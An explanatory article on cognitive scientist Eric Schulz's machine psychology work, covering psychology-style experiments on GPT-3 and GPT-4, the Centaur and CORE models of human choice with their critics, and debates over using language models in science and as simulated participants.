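# Eric Schulz on machine psychology, language models and science

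## What does Eric Schulz mean by machine psychology, and what has it found?

Eric Schulz is a cognitive scientist who studies artificial intelligence with the methods psychologists use on people. He directs the Institute for Human-Centered AI at Helmholtz Munich, a research centre, and is Professor of Machine Psychology at TU Munich. According to his Helmholtz Munich staff profile, *Dr. Eric Schulz*, he studied psychology in Berlin, took three master's degrees in cognitive science, statistics and computer science, and received his doctorate from University College London in 2017. He then spent two years at Harvard as a postdoctoral fellow, led a Max Planck research group in Tübingen from 2019, and moved to Munich in December 2023. His group's flagship project is Centaur, a language model that Schulz, his colleague Marcel Binz and others trained further to predict people's choices in psychology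 experiments.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that its developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early LLM with 175 billion adjustable numbers, or weights, on hundreds of billions of words. Any ability it has to weigh gambles or solve riddles emerged from that training, not from explicit programming. In a May 2024 interview, Helmholtz Munich's *Teaching AI Psychological Skills for Better Diagnosis and Therapies*, Schulz called such models "essentially a black box", which nobody can understand "just by looking at their weights". Psychologists have much the same problem with the human mind, so they design situations in which different ways of thinking lead to different behaviour. Schulz proposes to put the models through the same situations.

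The fullest definition comes from *Machine Psychology* (Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a review with Schulz as the last of eight authors. Thilo Hagendorff and Ishita Dasgupta drafted the review, which first circulated in 2023 and was published in *Science Advances* in 2026. It defines machine psychology as research that uses experiments borrowed from psychology and the other behavioural sciences to study how a model's outputs depend on its inputs. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues contrast this with mechanistic interpretability, which analyses weights and internal activity, but they see value in both.

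They also contrast it with benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that yields a score, used mainly to compare and improve models. Two models can both score 70 per cent even if one works the problems out and the other relies on a quirk in the wording. A psychological experiment starts from a hypothesis about how a system with a certain ability should behave differently from one without it. It needs good controls, because the predicted behaviour may have another cause. Failure is also hard to interpret. A person who makes a mistake on an easy sum has not lost the ability to add, and the review applies this old distinction between competence and performance to machines.

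Hagendorff and colleagues sort the work into four areas:

- heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts people use and the errors that follow from them;
- social interaction, including cooperation and reasoning about other minds;
- the psychology of language, for instance how a model handles sentences that lead the reader to a wrong first interpretation;
- learning, above all the ability of LLMs to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights.

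### GPT-3 as an experimental subject

Binz and Schulz (2022), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, were among the first to look for human biases in an LLM. Their results describe a model several generations old, but the study illustrates the method. They used the largest version of GPT-3 and turned off the randomness in its answers.

One of their tests was the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1983. Participants read that a woman named Linda is "outspoken, bright, and politically active", then choose whether it is more likely that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active as a feminist. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more likely than the first. GPT-3 chose the second option anyway, as people tend to do, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

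GPT-3's answer to the Linda problem may not show that it judges probability as people do, because the problem is so well known that the model's training text probably included it, along with the usual wrong answer. Linda was one of twelve short scenarios. GPT-3 answered six correctly and made the mistake people make on the other six. Binz and Schulz declined to say that it could pass for a human participant, because small changes to the scenarios could lead it to wrong answers. In one puzzle, the task is to pick which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. GPT-3 picked the right two, which most people do not, but it picked a wrong pair when the same cards appeared in a different order.

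So they moved to tasks that a program generates trial by trial, which a model cannot simply have memorised.

**Decision making.** GPT-3 chose between pairs of gambles in more than 13,000 problems and did better than chance but worse than people. It also showed three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had found in human choices, including a preference for certain outcomes over risky ones with a slightly higher expected value.

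**Information search.** In a slot-machine task with two options, GPT-3 had to learn from experience which one paid better. The measure was regret, the gap between the expected reward of the best option and that of the chosen one. GPT-3 did better than people, with an average regret of 2.72 compared with 3.24. But people deliberately try the less familiar option when they have many choices still to come, and GPT-3 showed no sign of doing this, a difference that a benchmark score alone would not reveal.

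Tests of deliberation gave mixed results for GPT-3. It gave the quick wrong answer to all three trick questions designed to invite one, but a second task suggested that it could deliberate. In that task, the player chooses between two spaceships and then looks for treasure. Each ship reaches its own planet 70 per cent of the time and the other planet 30 per cent of the time. Suppose the ship for planet X lands on Y and the player finds treasure there. A player acting from habit would take the same ship again. GPT-3 tended to switch to the ship that usually goes to Y, as a player with a working model of the task would.

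**Causal reasoning.** Binz and Schulz described substances A, B and C in wine casks to GPT-3 and asked it to predict how often C would occur after someone added B by hand. In one version, A causes both B and C, so adding B should make no difference to C. In the other, B causes A, which causes C, so adding B should change how often C occurs. People's predictions differ between the two versions. GPT-3 gave the same predictions in both, and Binz and Schulz concluded that its correct answers in the first had probably been accidental.

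They concluded that a system that only reads text will struggle with cause and effect, and that it will have to act on the world to match human thought. Schulz returned to this idea in his later work.

### Repeated games

The second large study examined social behaviour rather than solitary puzzles. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five LLMs play 1,224 two-player games, each over ten rounds with two options per round. (Lion Schulz is the second author and Eric Schulz is the last.) They scored each model by dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had played entirely in its favour. Three of the five models scored as follows.

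| Type of game | What makes it easy or hard | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win–win | One option is best for both players | 0.992 | 0.878 | 0.915 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma family | Betrayal pays each player, cooperation pays the pair | 0.871 | 0.838 | 0.731 |
| Unfair | One player can always win with correct play | 0.836 | 0.812 | 0.641 |
| Cyclic | No stable outcome exists | 0.806 | 0.749 | 0.634 |
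| Biased | Players gain by matching but prefer different options | 0.798 | 0.794 | 0.632 |
| Second-best | Both gain by settling for their second choice | 0.763 | 0.735 | 0.486 |

GPT-4 scored well in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it was unforgiving. In the version the researchers examined closely, each player earned 8 points when both cooperated and 5 when both defected, while a lone defector earned 10 and left the other with nothing. When GPT-4's partner defected in the first round and cooperated ever after, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It finished with 90 points and its partner with 10. If it had forgiven the partner at once, it would have earned 72 and the partner 82. This is good play for a player who cares only about its own total, and game theory recommends defection when both sides know which round is the last, but the pair together earned 100 points instead of 154. GPT-4 did cooperate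 again when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, and people respond to that information in a similar way.

GPT-4's play in the other game they examined closely, the Battle of the Sexes, can't be defended in the same way. Two players want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same activity, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. Otherwise, neither gets any. People often end up taking turns. With a partner that took turns, GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round and scored 50 points, when alternating would have scored 85.

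When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move, it predicted correctly from the fifth round on, or from the third when it only observed the game. It had noticed the pattern but did not use it when choosing its own moves. Having GPT-4 state a prediction before each move largely fixed this. The researchers then tested both versions with 195 people. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated better and scored higher with the version that predicted first. They were also more likely to think that version was human.

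### The May 2024 interview and the evidence since

In the Helmholtz Munich interview, Schulz made four claims about what the models are like. He was speaking for himself, and several of the papers that bear on these claims are his own.

Schulz said that machines and people can share cognitive biases "like overconfidence". The GPT-3 study supports the general idea, although it did not test overconfidence. By August 2024, however, the review he co-wrote reported that human-like biases had "largely disappeared in the latest generation of LLMs". Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that the classic problems may have become too easy, or that the models may have seen the answers in training, in which case the disappearance means little. Either way, Schulz's claim describes the GPT-3 generation and is out of date as a general statement.

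He also said that machines lack a "Theory of Mind", the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to oneself and others. This was too strong even at the time. The same review notes that GPT-3 struggled with the standard tests but that later models showed "an increasing ability to reliably infer unobservable mental states in others". Critics have replied that such success depends on the exact wording of the test. The Battle of the Sexes result suggests a narrower and better-supported claim, that GPT-4 could predict another player but failed to act on the prediction. Evidence from pictures is less favourable to the models but also harder to interpret. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, tested five models that accept images, and none came close to human judgements in the tasks about other agents' goals. In the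 preprint, Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2023) report that in one of these tasks even the strongest models had trouble counting the one to three boxes in the scene, so the models may have failed because they misread the picture rather than because they couldn't reason about minds.

The third claim was that AI systems often respond "without forward planning". Akata and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round, as a player who looks ahead might, and they suggest that it may lack a mechanism for long-term strategic planning. GPT-3's behaviour with the spaceships is evidence against the claim. More important, the game studies made each model reply with a single token, the smallest unit of text it can produce, which left it no room to write out a plan. Models did better when they could reason first, and Akata and colleagues noted in 2025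 that some LLMs do so by default. The claim fits a model that must answer immediately, but it is out of date as a description of AI systems in general, and a study whose newest models date from 2023 cannot show that it holds for current ones.

Schulz called the last claim his most surprising finding. He said GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, was "almost as accurate" as people at predicting from pictures whether block towers would stand or fall. The published study used 100 photographs of real wooden towers and 107 people. GPT-4V did only slightly better than chance, but the people averaged just 65.6 per cent, where guessing gives about 50. The reported odds ratio of 2.6 would correspond to roughly 62 per cent correct, if stable and unstable towers were equally common and GPT-4V erred equally often on both. Schulz's remark is therefore defensible on accuracy alone, but GPT-4V's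 judgements tracked human ones far more weakly than one person's tracked the average of the group. No model reached human level in any domain tested, and the team's most optimistic answer to whether anyone had yet built machines that think like people was "Not quite."

Schulz said the tower results showed that a model could grasp the laws of physics from data alone, without physical interaction, which is nearly the opposite of what he and Binz had argued in 2022. His group has since tested both ideas on smaller models whose weights anyone can download. In *Testing the limits of fine-tuning to improve reasoning in vision language models*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained models on thousands of computer-generated towers with the correct answers. On new towers of the same kind, the models were right 68 to 83 per cent of the time, as good as people or better. On photographs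 of real towers with the same number of blocks, they beat chance only for towers of four. Training on stability also didn't help them judge whether a pile would collapse without one of its blocks, although that is nearly the same question.

In *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?*, Schulze Buschoff, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting would help models learn. One group of models learned by trial and error, choosing how far to move a block and receiving a reward that depended on whether the tower stood. A second group learned from worked examples. Both became nearly perfect at their own task, but neither transferred reliably to related ones. After training on stability judgements, models taught by the two methods scored 60 and 59 per cent on the real towers, below the human average. The models' internal activity contained the information needed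 to judge stability even before this training, but the models did not use it on new tasks. The researchers concluded that the models had learned shortcuts specific to each task.

That counts against Schulz's reading of the towers and doesn't support the 2022 hope for interaction either, but it is a limited test of both. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-4V is estimated to have, and in most of the experiments a model made one move and was not shown what happened to the tower.

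## Can a language model be a model of the human mind?

The studies so far tried to understand language models. Schulz also wants to turn one into a model of people. Schulz (2024) presented Centaur in *Towards a Foundation Model of Cognitive Science*, a talk at Harvard's Kempner Institute that October. According to his abstract, Centaur predicted human behaviour better than single-task models did and could produce human-like data "for completely new tasks altogether".

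A foundation model is a large, general model that researchers can adapt to many uses. A foundation model of cognition would differ from most models in cognitive science, which cover one kind of task. Prospect theory, for instance, is an influential account of how people choose between gambles, but it does not cover learning or planning. Allen Newell, a founder of the field, called for unified theories in 1990, and researchers have been searching for them since.

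*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the same month as the talk, called the model "the first foundation model of human cognition". *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025), the version *Nature* published in July 2025, dropped the word "first" but kept the larger claim, that Centaur can predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment "expressible in natural language". The paper has forty authors, with Binz first and Schulz last, and most of the press quotations about it are Binz's. Schulz's one comment in Helmholtz Munich's *AI That Thinks Like Us* was "We're just getting started and already seeing enormous potential."

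### Building Centaur

The researchers first collected 160 experiments with public data on every choice, and wrote out each participant's session as text by hand. A transcript for the spaceship task gives the instructions, then lists which ship the person chose on each trial, where it landed and whether there was treasure. The resulting dataset, Psych-101, contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people.

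They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, on these transcripts. They kept Llama's weights fixed and trained small additions to its layers, called low-rank adapters. A layer with weights W, which used to turn its input X into XW, now computes XW + αXL₁L₂. L₁ and L₂ are thin matrices that share an inner dimension of eight, so the adapters are only 0.15 per cent of Llama's size.

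During training, the model read whole transcripts but was corrected only on its predictions of human choices, so it learned to predict what participants did, not to write instructions for experiments. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor. The researchers set aside data from 10 per cent of the participants in each experiment for testing.

### Tests on new people and new tasks

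Before each choice, Centaur assigns a probability to every possible response. The researchers took the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the response the person made, removed the minus sign, and averaged over all responses. The result is called the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. A model that always gives the person's response a probability of 1 scores 0, and one that always gives two options equal probability scores 0.69.

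| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Single-task cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story: flying carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| New structure: three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain: logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of 64 per cent to the choice the person made, compared with 57 per cent for the cognitive models, which scored 0.56. The gain per choice is modest, but Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect, because each cognitive model used a single set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could pick up a person's habits from the earlier part of the transcript.

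The carpet test shows what the researchers mean by generalisation. Psych-101 contains versions of the spaceship task, but none in which the player chooses between carpets instead of ships. The logic of the game is the same in the carpet version. Centaur kept its advantage there, although a model that had only learned which words follow "spaceship" should have lost it.

The other two tests are harder to interpret. With three slot machines, random guessing scores 1.10, so the cognitive model, at 0.98, was a weak baseline. Its parameters came from a two-machine task and transferred badly. In logical reasoning, fine-tuning helped, but a score of 1.65 still means that the model gave each response a typical probability of only 19 per cent.

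Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play alone, with its own choices fed back into the transcript. In a slot-machine task, it earned about as much as people did (54.1 points on average, against 52.8) and deliberately tried the less familiar machine about as often, which GPT-3 had not done. In another test, Centaur predicted the moves of human players in economic games with 64 per cent accuracy, but those of an artificial player with matching statistics with only 35 per cent. People are also worse at predicting artificial players. Russ Poldrack, a cognitive scientist at Stanford who did not work on the study, told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur was "pretty impressive".

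### Where Centaur stops behaving like a person

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, called Centaur "absurd". O'Grady (2025) covered the dispute for *Science* in *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind. Others are skeptical*. Bowers and his colleagues had tested Centaur's short-term memory, and it recalled up to 256 digits, while people commonly manage about seven. According to O'Grady's article, they could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond in a test of reaction time.

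The digit result is easy to explain, because a language model can use the whole prompt whenever it produces the next word and so doesn't have to forget the start of a list. But a memory test is easy to write out in words, so the result is a clear counterexample to the claim about "any experiment". It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that Centaur predicts choices in experiments similar to those in Psych-101.

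The *Nature* paper does report success with response times, but this doesn't answer Bowers's objection. Binz and colleagues calculated how uncertain Centaur was about each choice and used a statistical model to convert that uncertainty into a time, on the principle that people take longer when they are less sure. They did not have Centaur generate the times itself. Its uncertainty accounted for more of the variation in response times than that of the cognitive models (0.87 against 0.77). This makes it a useful measure of how hard a choice is, but doesn't give Centaur a human sense of time.

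Bowers and colleagues (2025) add in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that nobody had severely tested the model. A model can predict the next choice well on average and still fail to reproduce the particular effects on which psychologists build theories. This criticism seems fair for the 2025 paper that introduced Centaur, which reported free-standing simulations for only three kinds of experiment.

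### Does Centaur use the task at all?

Other critics suspect that Centaur predicts well for the wrong reason. People repeat themselves, alternate and fall into habits, so a model could predict well from the sequence of key presses alone. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed the task, left only the past choices, and found that Centaur could still beat cognitive models.

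Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text of the four tasks on which Centaur did best. They deleted the instructions, deleted everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur does not understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

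Liu and Ding measured how well Centaur predicted people's choices, so their test had no correct answers. Centaur's predictions were significantly worse under all three changes than with the original text, so it was using some of what the changes removed. News coverage made the result sound simpler. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* described the false instruction as "Please choose option A" and reported that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers.

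The test with the letter J is also weaker than it looks. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants would do, not to follow instructions. If a transcript opens with an instruction to press J and then shows someone pressing other keys, a sensible reader would expect that person to keep ignoring it.

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) tested the suspicion much more widely. They trained fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101 and tested eight of them on 27 experiments, removing information in stages. They scaled each model's advantage over guessing so that it was 1 with the full text. Without instructions, the advantage was 0.84, which agrees with Liu and Ding. They then replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they received with vague phrases such as "a shape"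 or "some points", but kept the layout of each trial. The advantage fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the choices, it was −0.26.

So these models depend heavily on what happened in the experiment and very little on the instructions. Oh and Gobet found that Xie and Zhu's result held for the two tasks both teams examined, but not on average. However, Oh and Gobet tested models built to resemble Centaur, not Centaur itself. Such vague phrases also never appeared in training, so some of the collapse may come from unfamiliar text. Even so, the simple version of the shortcut theory does not fit a loss this large.

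Another possible shortcut is contamination, meaning that the answers were already in the training data. Schulz described Centaur at Birkbeck, University of London, in November 2024, and the cognitive scientist Ulrike Hahn discussed his talk online in *We had our first talk in the seminar series*. She argued that the model could not have learned the answers from published papers, because they report summaries such as "80% of the time" and not each person's choices. A statistician replied that lecture notes often list the options along with the one most people prefer. But Llama was trained on the same notes, so they cannot by themselves explain why Centaur does better than Llama.

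### Prediction and explanation

Some critics would object even if Centaur predicted every choice. Olivia Guest, a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University, told The New York Times that no theory of cognition had gone into building Centaur, so its predictions reveal little about the mind. She called prediction "a red herring." Gary Lupyan of Indiana University said, "The goal is understanding." Bowers compared Centaur to a digital clock, which can match an analogue clock to the minute but works in a completely different way.

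Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop this point in *Not Even Wrong*, arguing that a theory has to rule things out. No serious theory of cognition allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, or people to pick up a habit from actions that bring no reward. If people did behave like that, Centaur's fine-tuning procedure would presumably learn the pattern just as well, because nothing in the procedure would prevent it. Orr and colleagues did not train a model to test this. They praise Psych-101 and the collaboration behind it, but conclude that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition.

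Binz largely accepted this. He told The New York Times that Centaur doesn't really point to a new theory of the mind yet, "at least not out of the box". He hoped instead that it would serve as a benchmark for new theories.

Hahn had made an independent case for that use after the Birkbeck talk. Where such models predict people better than existing theories do, she wrote, they show "how much there is to explain". Human choices are partly random, so even a perfect theory would make errors. A psychologist whose theory scores 0.56 cannot tell from that number whether the theory is nearly complete or missing something important. If Centaur scores a better 0.44 on the same choices, the theory must be missing something. This reasoning holds whether or not Centaur resembles a mind, so the clock comparison doesn't refute it.

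The benchmark sets only a lower limit on how much is predictable, since a better model might predict more. Oh and Gobet argue that it is trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment in the training data. On 18 experiments from outside Psych-101, only three of their fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning.

### From a benchmark to a readable theory

The *Nature* paper includes one worked example of how a benchmark can lead to an explanation. Participants saw two products and guessed which was better. Four experts had approved or rejected each product, and participants knew each expert's reliability, which ranged from 60 to 90 per cent.

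Binz and colleagues first asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons step by step, to explain people's choices in words. Its explanation was that people choose the option that more experts approve of, and follow the best expert only to break a tie. The researchers wrote this rule as a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion, which gives lower scores to models that predict well with few parameters. The rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5, so the rule had missed some pattern in people's choices.

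The researchers then examined the ten choices on which Centaur had the greatest advantage. Each time, the person had picked the product with fewer approvals but the support of a better expert. They therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend of two parts. One part counts all approvals equally, and the other gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A number σ between 0 and 1 sets how much the second part counts.

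Suppose the best expert approves only product A and the two worst approve only product B. B wins by 2 to 1 if each approval counts equally, but A wins by 1 to 0.375 under the ranked weights. The blend favours A once σ is above about 0.62. The blended model scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and anyone can read it. It also changed the conclusion about the experiment, because comparing the original candidates had suggested that people weigh each expert by reliability.

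Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) automated the whole procedure in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, a paper with Schulz as last author. A second language model received the choices that a theory had failed to predict and rewrote the theory's code. After five rounds the average score was 80.7 and the best version scored 71.7 (lower is better). This is a good answer to the objection that prediction does not lead to better theories, but the paper uses the same experiment as the earlier one.

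It is also unclear how much Centaur itself contributes. In the Kempner talk, Schulz mentioned early results from another model, which turns behavioural data directly into Python code for a cognitive model. Oh and Gobet note that a method of this kind from Schulz's group matched or exceeded Centaur without fine-tuning.

### Psych-201 and CORE

The group has since replaced its dataset and proposed a very different kind of model. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) introduced Psych-201, a dataset of 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. They used it to compare base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions or to reason. The base models predicted people better in almost every comparison. The differences were small, but in Alibaba's Qwen models they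 grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Training a model to be a better assistant therefore doesn't improve it as a model of the mind, and may make it worse.

Centaur is an exception, because its extra training was aimed at matching human behaviour. On new tasks from Psych-201, it improved by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is better evidence that it generalises than the few tests in the *Nature* paper.

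Binz and Schulz have since moved some way towards the critics' position. In *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (2026), they call Centaur a black box and present CORE, a newer model with about 450,000 parameters, compared with Centaur's 70 billion. Binz conceived the study and wrote the paper, while Schulz edited the final draft and secured funding.

CORE starts from principles that psychologists already accept. It reads a transcript as a string of speech sounds and stores links between items in a memory. At each step it compares the incoming item with the memory's prediction and stores only the difference. How quickly it learns and forgets depends on the context. CORE stacks six of these memories, and the last one produces the prediction.

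On held-out sessions from 62 studies, CORE averaged 0.44 per choice and Centaur 0.65 (lower is better), and CORE did better in 47 of the studies. CORE had an advantage because it was trained on other participants from those same studies, while Centaur was fine-tuned only on Psych-101. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary neural network of similar design, of the type behind language models. It averaged 0.55, and CORE did better in all 62 studies.

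Binz and Schulz also ran the kind of test that Bowers had said was missing. They had CORE simulate whole experiments and checked whether 67 published effects appeared in its choices. It reproduced 50 of them, but only 22 with one memory layer instead of six. CORE did worst on language and social judgement, probably because it was trained only on psychology experiments and lacks the general knowledge that Centaur got from Llama. It also has no mechanism for planning, and its choices lacked the sign of planning in one of three experiments with the same structure as the spaceship task.

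Guest's complaint that no theory went into the model does not apply to CORE, but the demand for an explanation still applies in part. Binz and Schulz acknowledge that CORE's principles are readable but its computations are not. Training determines what CORE stores and how fast it forgets, and no theory yet explains the resulting values.

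## How should scientists use language models, and can they replace human participants?

Centaur and CORE are models that scientists build and study. Schulz has also argued about how scientists should use ordinary LLMs in their own work, mainly in a debate article he co-supervised. In *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), four groups of researchers each state a position and then respond to the others. The article first circulated in December 2023 and was published in *PNAS* in January 2025.

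Schulz led a group of six that included Binz, and the psychologist Marco Marelli led another. The linguist Emily Bender wrote with Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, and the neuroscientists Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman wrote together.

### Assistant or tool?

Schulz's group argues that working with an LLM "will not be fundamentally different" from working with a research assistant or a doctoral student. Most researchers in its members' labs already used LLMs to revise drafts, write code, word questionnaires and summarise papers. The group thought the quality of this work had improved, but acknowledged that its impression might be biased. LLMs make mistakes, plagiarise and invent things, but so do people, and science already deals with these problems by requiring authors to check their information, cite their sources, disclose their methods and take responsibility for the result. The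 group therefore concludes that LLMs require no new rules.

The group also followed its own advice in writing its position. GPT-4 wrote the first draft from meeting notes in September 2023, which the group disclosed in the text. Schulz signed the result, but its wording is poor evidence of how he would put things himself.

Bender, Bergstrom and West reject the whole comparison. They write that an LLM models which word forms occur together in text, not the information a reader would get from that text. Schulz's group answers that this "oversimplifies" modern systems, because further training on instructions and human feedback lets them combine concepts, criticise their own output and help solve problems. This reply describes what the models can do, so it only partly answers the objection, which was about whether their output means anything.

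Bender's group also expected small, purpose-built programs to beat LLMs at most scientific tasks, while Schulz's group expected researchers to prefer one general tool, because building and learning a special one for every job takes too long. This disagreement is easier to check, and recent evidence fits the second prediction better. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) had an LLM rework the published data and code behind 4,452 economics articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 articles or their appendices, sped up a calculation more than tenfold without loss of accuracy in 496, and developed a new extension of the analysis in 923. A professor would otherwise give this work to an assistant. The flagged discrepancies are not yet proven errors, however, and Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor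 for Anthropic, which makes LLMs.

Marelli's group agrees that LLMs are useful but disputes the word "collaborator". A supervisor can correct a student and expect the student to learn, ask for reasons, and hold the student to account. The group thinks none of this is possible with an LLM. It is also hard to know an LLM's limits, because nobody can foresee when it will go wrong. Bender's group agrees that an LLM can't be held responsible.

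Schulz's group replies that using an LLM is like any collaboration, a slow process of checking facts and revising arguments. (The reply attributes a warning against blind trust to Marelli's group, but in the published article that warning appears in the Schulz group's own text.) The reply doesn't address accountability, where the comparison is weakest. If authors remain wholly responsible for whatever an LLM contributes, they are in that respect using a tool. The comparison works better as advice about what to expect, because people shouldn't rely on an LLM without checking its output, the way they rely on a calculator.

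Botvinick and Gershman look further ahead, to AI that could do every part of science. Even then, they would have people choose the problems and would keep human understanding as the goal. They argue that the importance of a problem depends on values, and that values change. For example, psychiatry no longer treats homosexuality as a disorder, and climate scientists now study regions they used to neglect.

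Schulz's group rejects the restriction on AI systems choosing research problems. If a system had a record of picking fruitful topics and followed ethical and legal guidelines, the group sees no reason to refuse its help: "we should take any help we can get." This is a good argument for letting a system propose topics, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because people would judge which topics had been fruitful by the values they hold now. The group's reply also leaves out human understanding, although its work on turning Centaur's predictions into a readable rule suggests that it shares that goal.

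Schulz's group and Bender's group both say that science needs no new rules for using LLMs, but for nearly opposite reasons. Schulz's group thinks existing norms are enough to keep the use of LLMs responsible. Bender's group thinks those norms already forbid the uses it objects to. It regards first drafts written by LLMs, which would include the GPT-4 draft, as plagiarism because nobody can trace where the wording came from.

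The dispute over autonomy and credit has since become practical. In the economics project, an LLM devised new analyses, but these fitted the goals and assumptions of the original articles. Schwartz and colleagues also disclose that they used LLMs in the analysis and writing of their own paper, which lists only the three of them as authors.

### The case for open models

The Schulz group wants open models, which researchers can download and keep unchanged, to become the main LLMs used in science. This proposal is sound whether or not an LLM resembles an assistant. Companies can alter proprietary models without telling anyone. While revising one of its papers, the group could no longer reproduce its first results, probably because the provider had changed the model. The group also cites another team that could not replicate its own ChatGPT and GPT-4 results three months later, when some scores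 had dropped significantly. Researchers can also run open models locally, which lets them use the models on confidential material, such as a manuscript under review.

Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, raised the worry about silent changes again in 2026, this time about social science that relies on GPT-4. Schulz's group followed its own recommendation when it built Centaur on an open model.

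But the group's claim that open models give researchers control over "all aspects of the model" is too strong, because a developer can release the weights and keep the training data secret. Researchers then can't rule out that the training data included the study they want to run. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that anyone who wants a model to stand in for people needs either a model with documented training data or a study newer than that data. They also note that the largest proprietary models have tended to imitate people best, so using an open model may reduce accuracy.

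### Simulated participants

A simulated participant is a language model that answers in place of a person in a study. Bender's group says that using one "amounts to fabricating data". Schulz's group did not answer this charge and had little chance to, because Bender's group made it in the final round. But Bender's group had already written in its opening position that anyone studying human opinions or behaviour needs "to work with actual people", and Schulz's group did not answer that either.

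Schulz does not appear to have said publicly whether models could replace participants altogether. The best guide to his view is his group's plans for Centaur. The abstract of his Harvard talk promised human-like data for completely new tasks, and the group has proposed using such a model to try out experiments before running them on people. Binz went further, saying in the Helmholtz Munich press release that Centaur was "like a virtual laboratory". The introduction to the *PNAS* article, which Schulz helped to edit, mentions using models to run pilot studies, supplement human data and substitute for participants, but only as other researchers' suggestions.

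Some of those uses are riskier than others. In a pilot, a researcher simulates a study and then runs it on people, so the results contain no simulated answers that could count as fabricated data. If the researcher adds simulated answers to human ones, there are still some human data to check them against, but not if the simulated answers replace the human ones entirely. Bender's charge fits a researcher who passes off simulated answers as evidence about people, but it is too broad for the other uses.

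### Trying out a study

The strongest support for piloting comes from a 2026 study in *Nature* led by the Harvard psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar. Her team collected 70 survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants in the United States. They gave GPT-4 descriptions of hypothetical respondents and the messages and questions from each experiment, then had it estimate how the respondents would answer under each condition. The predicted effect was the difference between the estimates for different conditions. In an earlier version of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory of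 published results cannot explain it.

GPT-4 was better at ranking treatments than at estimating the size of their effects. It predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones, as Bickley points out in his commentary on the study. The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on GPT-4's estimate would recruit about a quarter of the people required. Predictions were most accurate when the team combined GPT-4's with those of human forecasters.

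Newer models can forecast effect sizes fairly well. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, collected forecasts for 889 effects from 39 papers whose results came out in 2026, after the models' training data ended. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations, and the forecasts were substantially better than a guess of no effect. Vivalt asked the models to predict the results directly, without simulating participants, so a researcher who only wants a forecast may not need to simulate them.

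A pilot should also show when an effect is absent, and simulations have done this badly. Hullman and colleagues cite a replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management. LLMs reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. If both rates held for the same model, a positive result in the simulation would not be evidence that the effect exists. Simulations therefore look more useful for choosing between designs than for deciding whether an idea is right.

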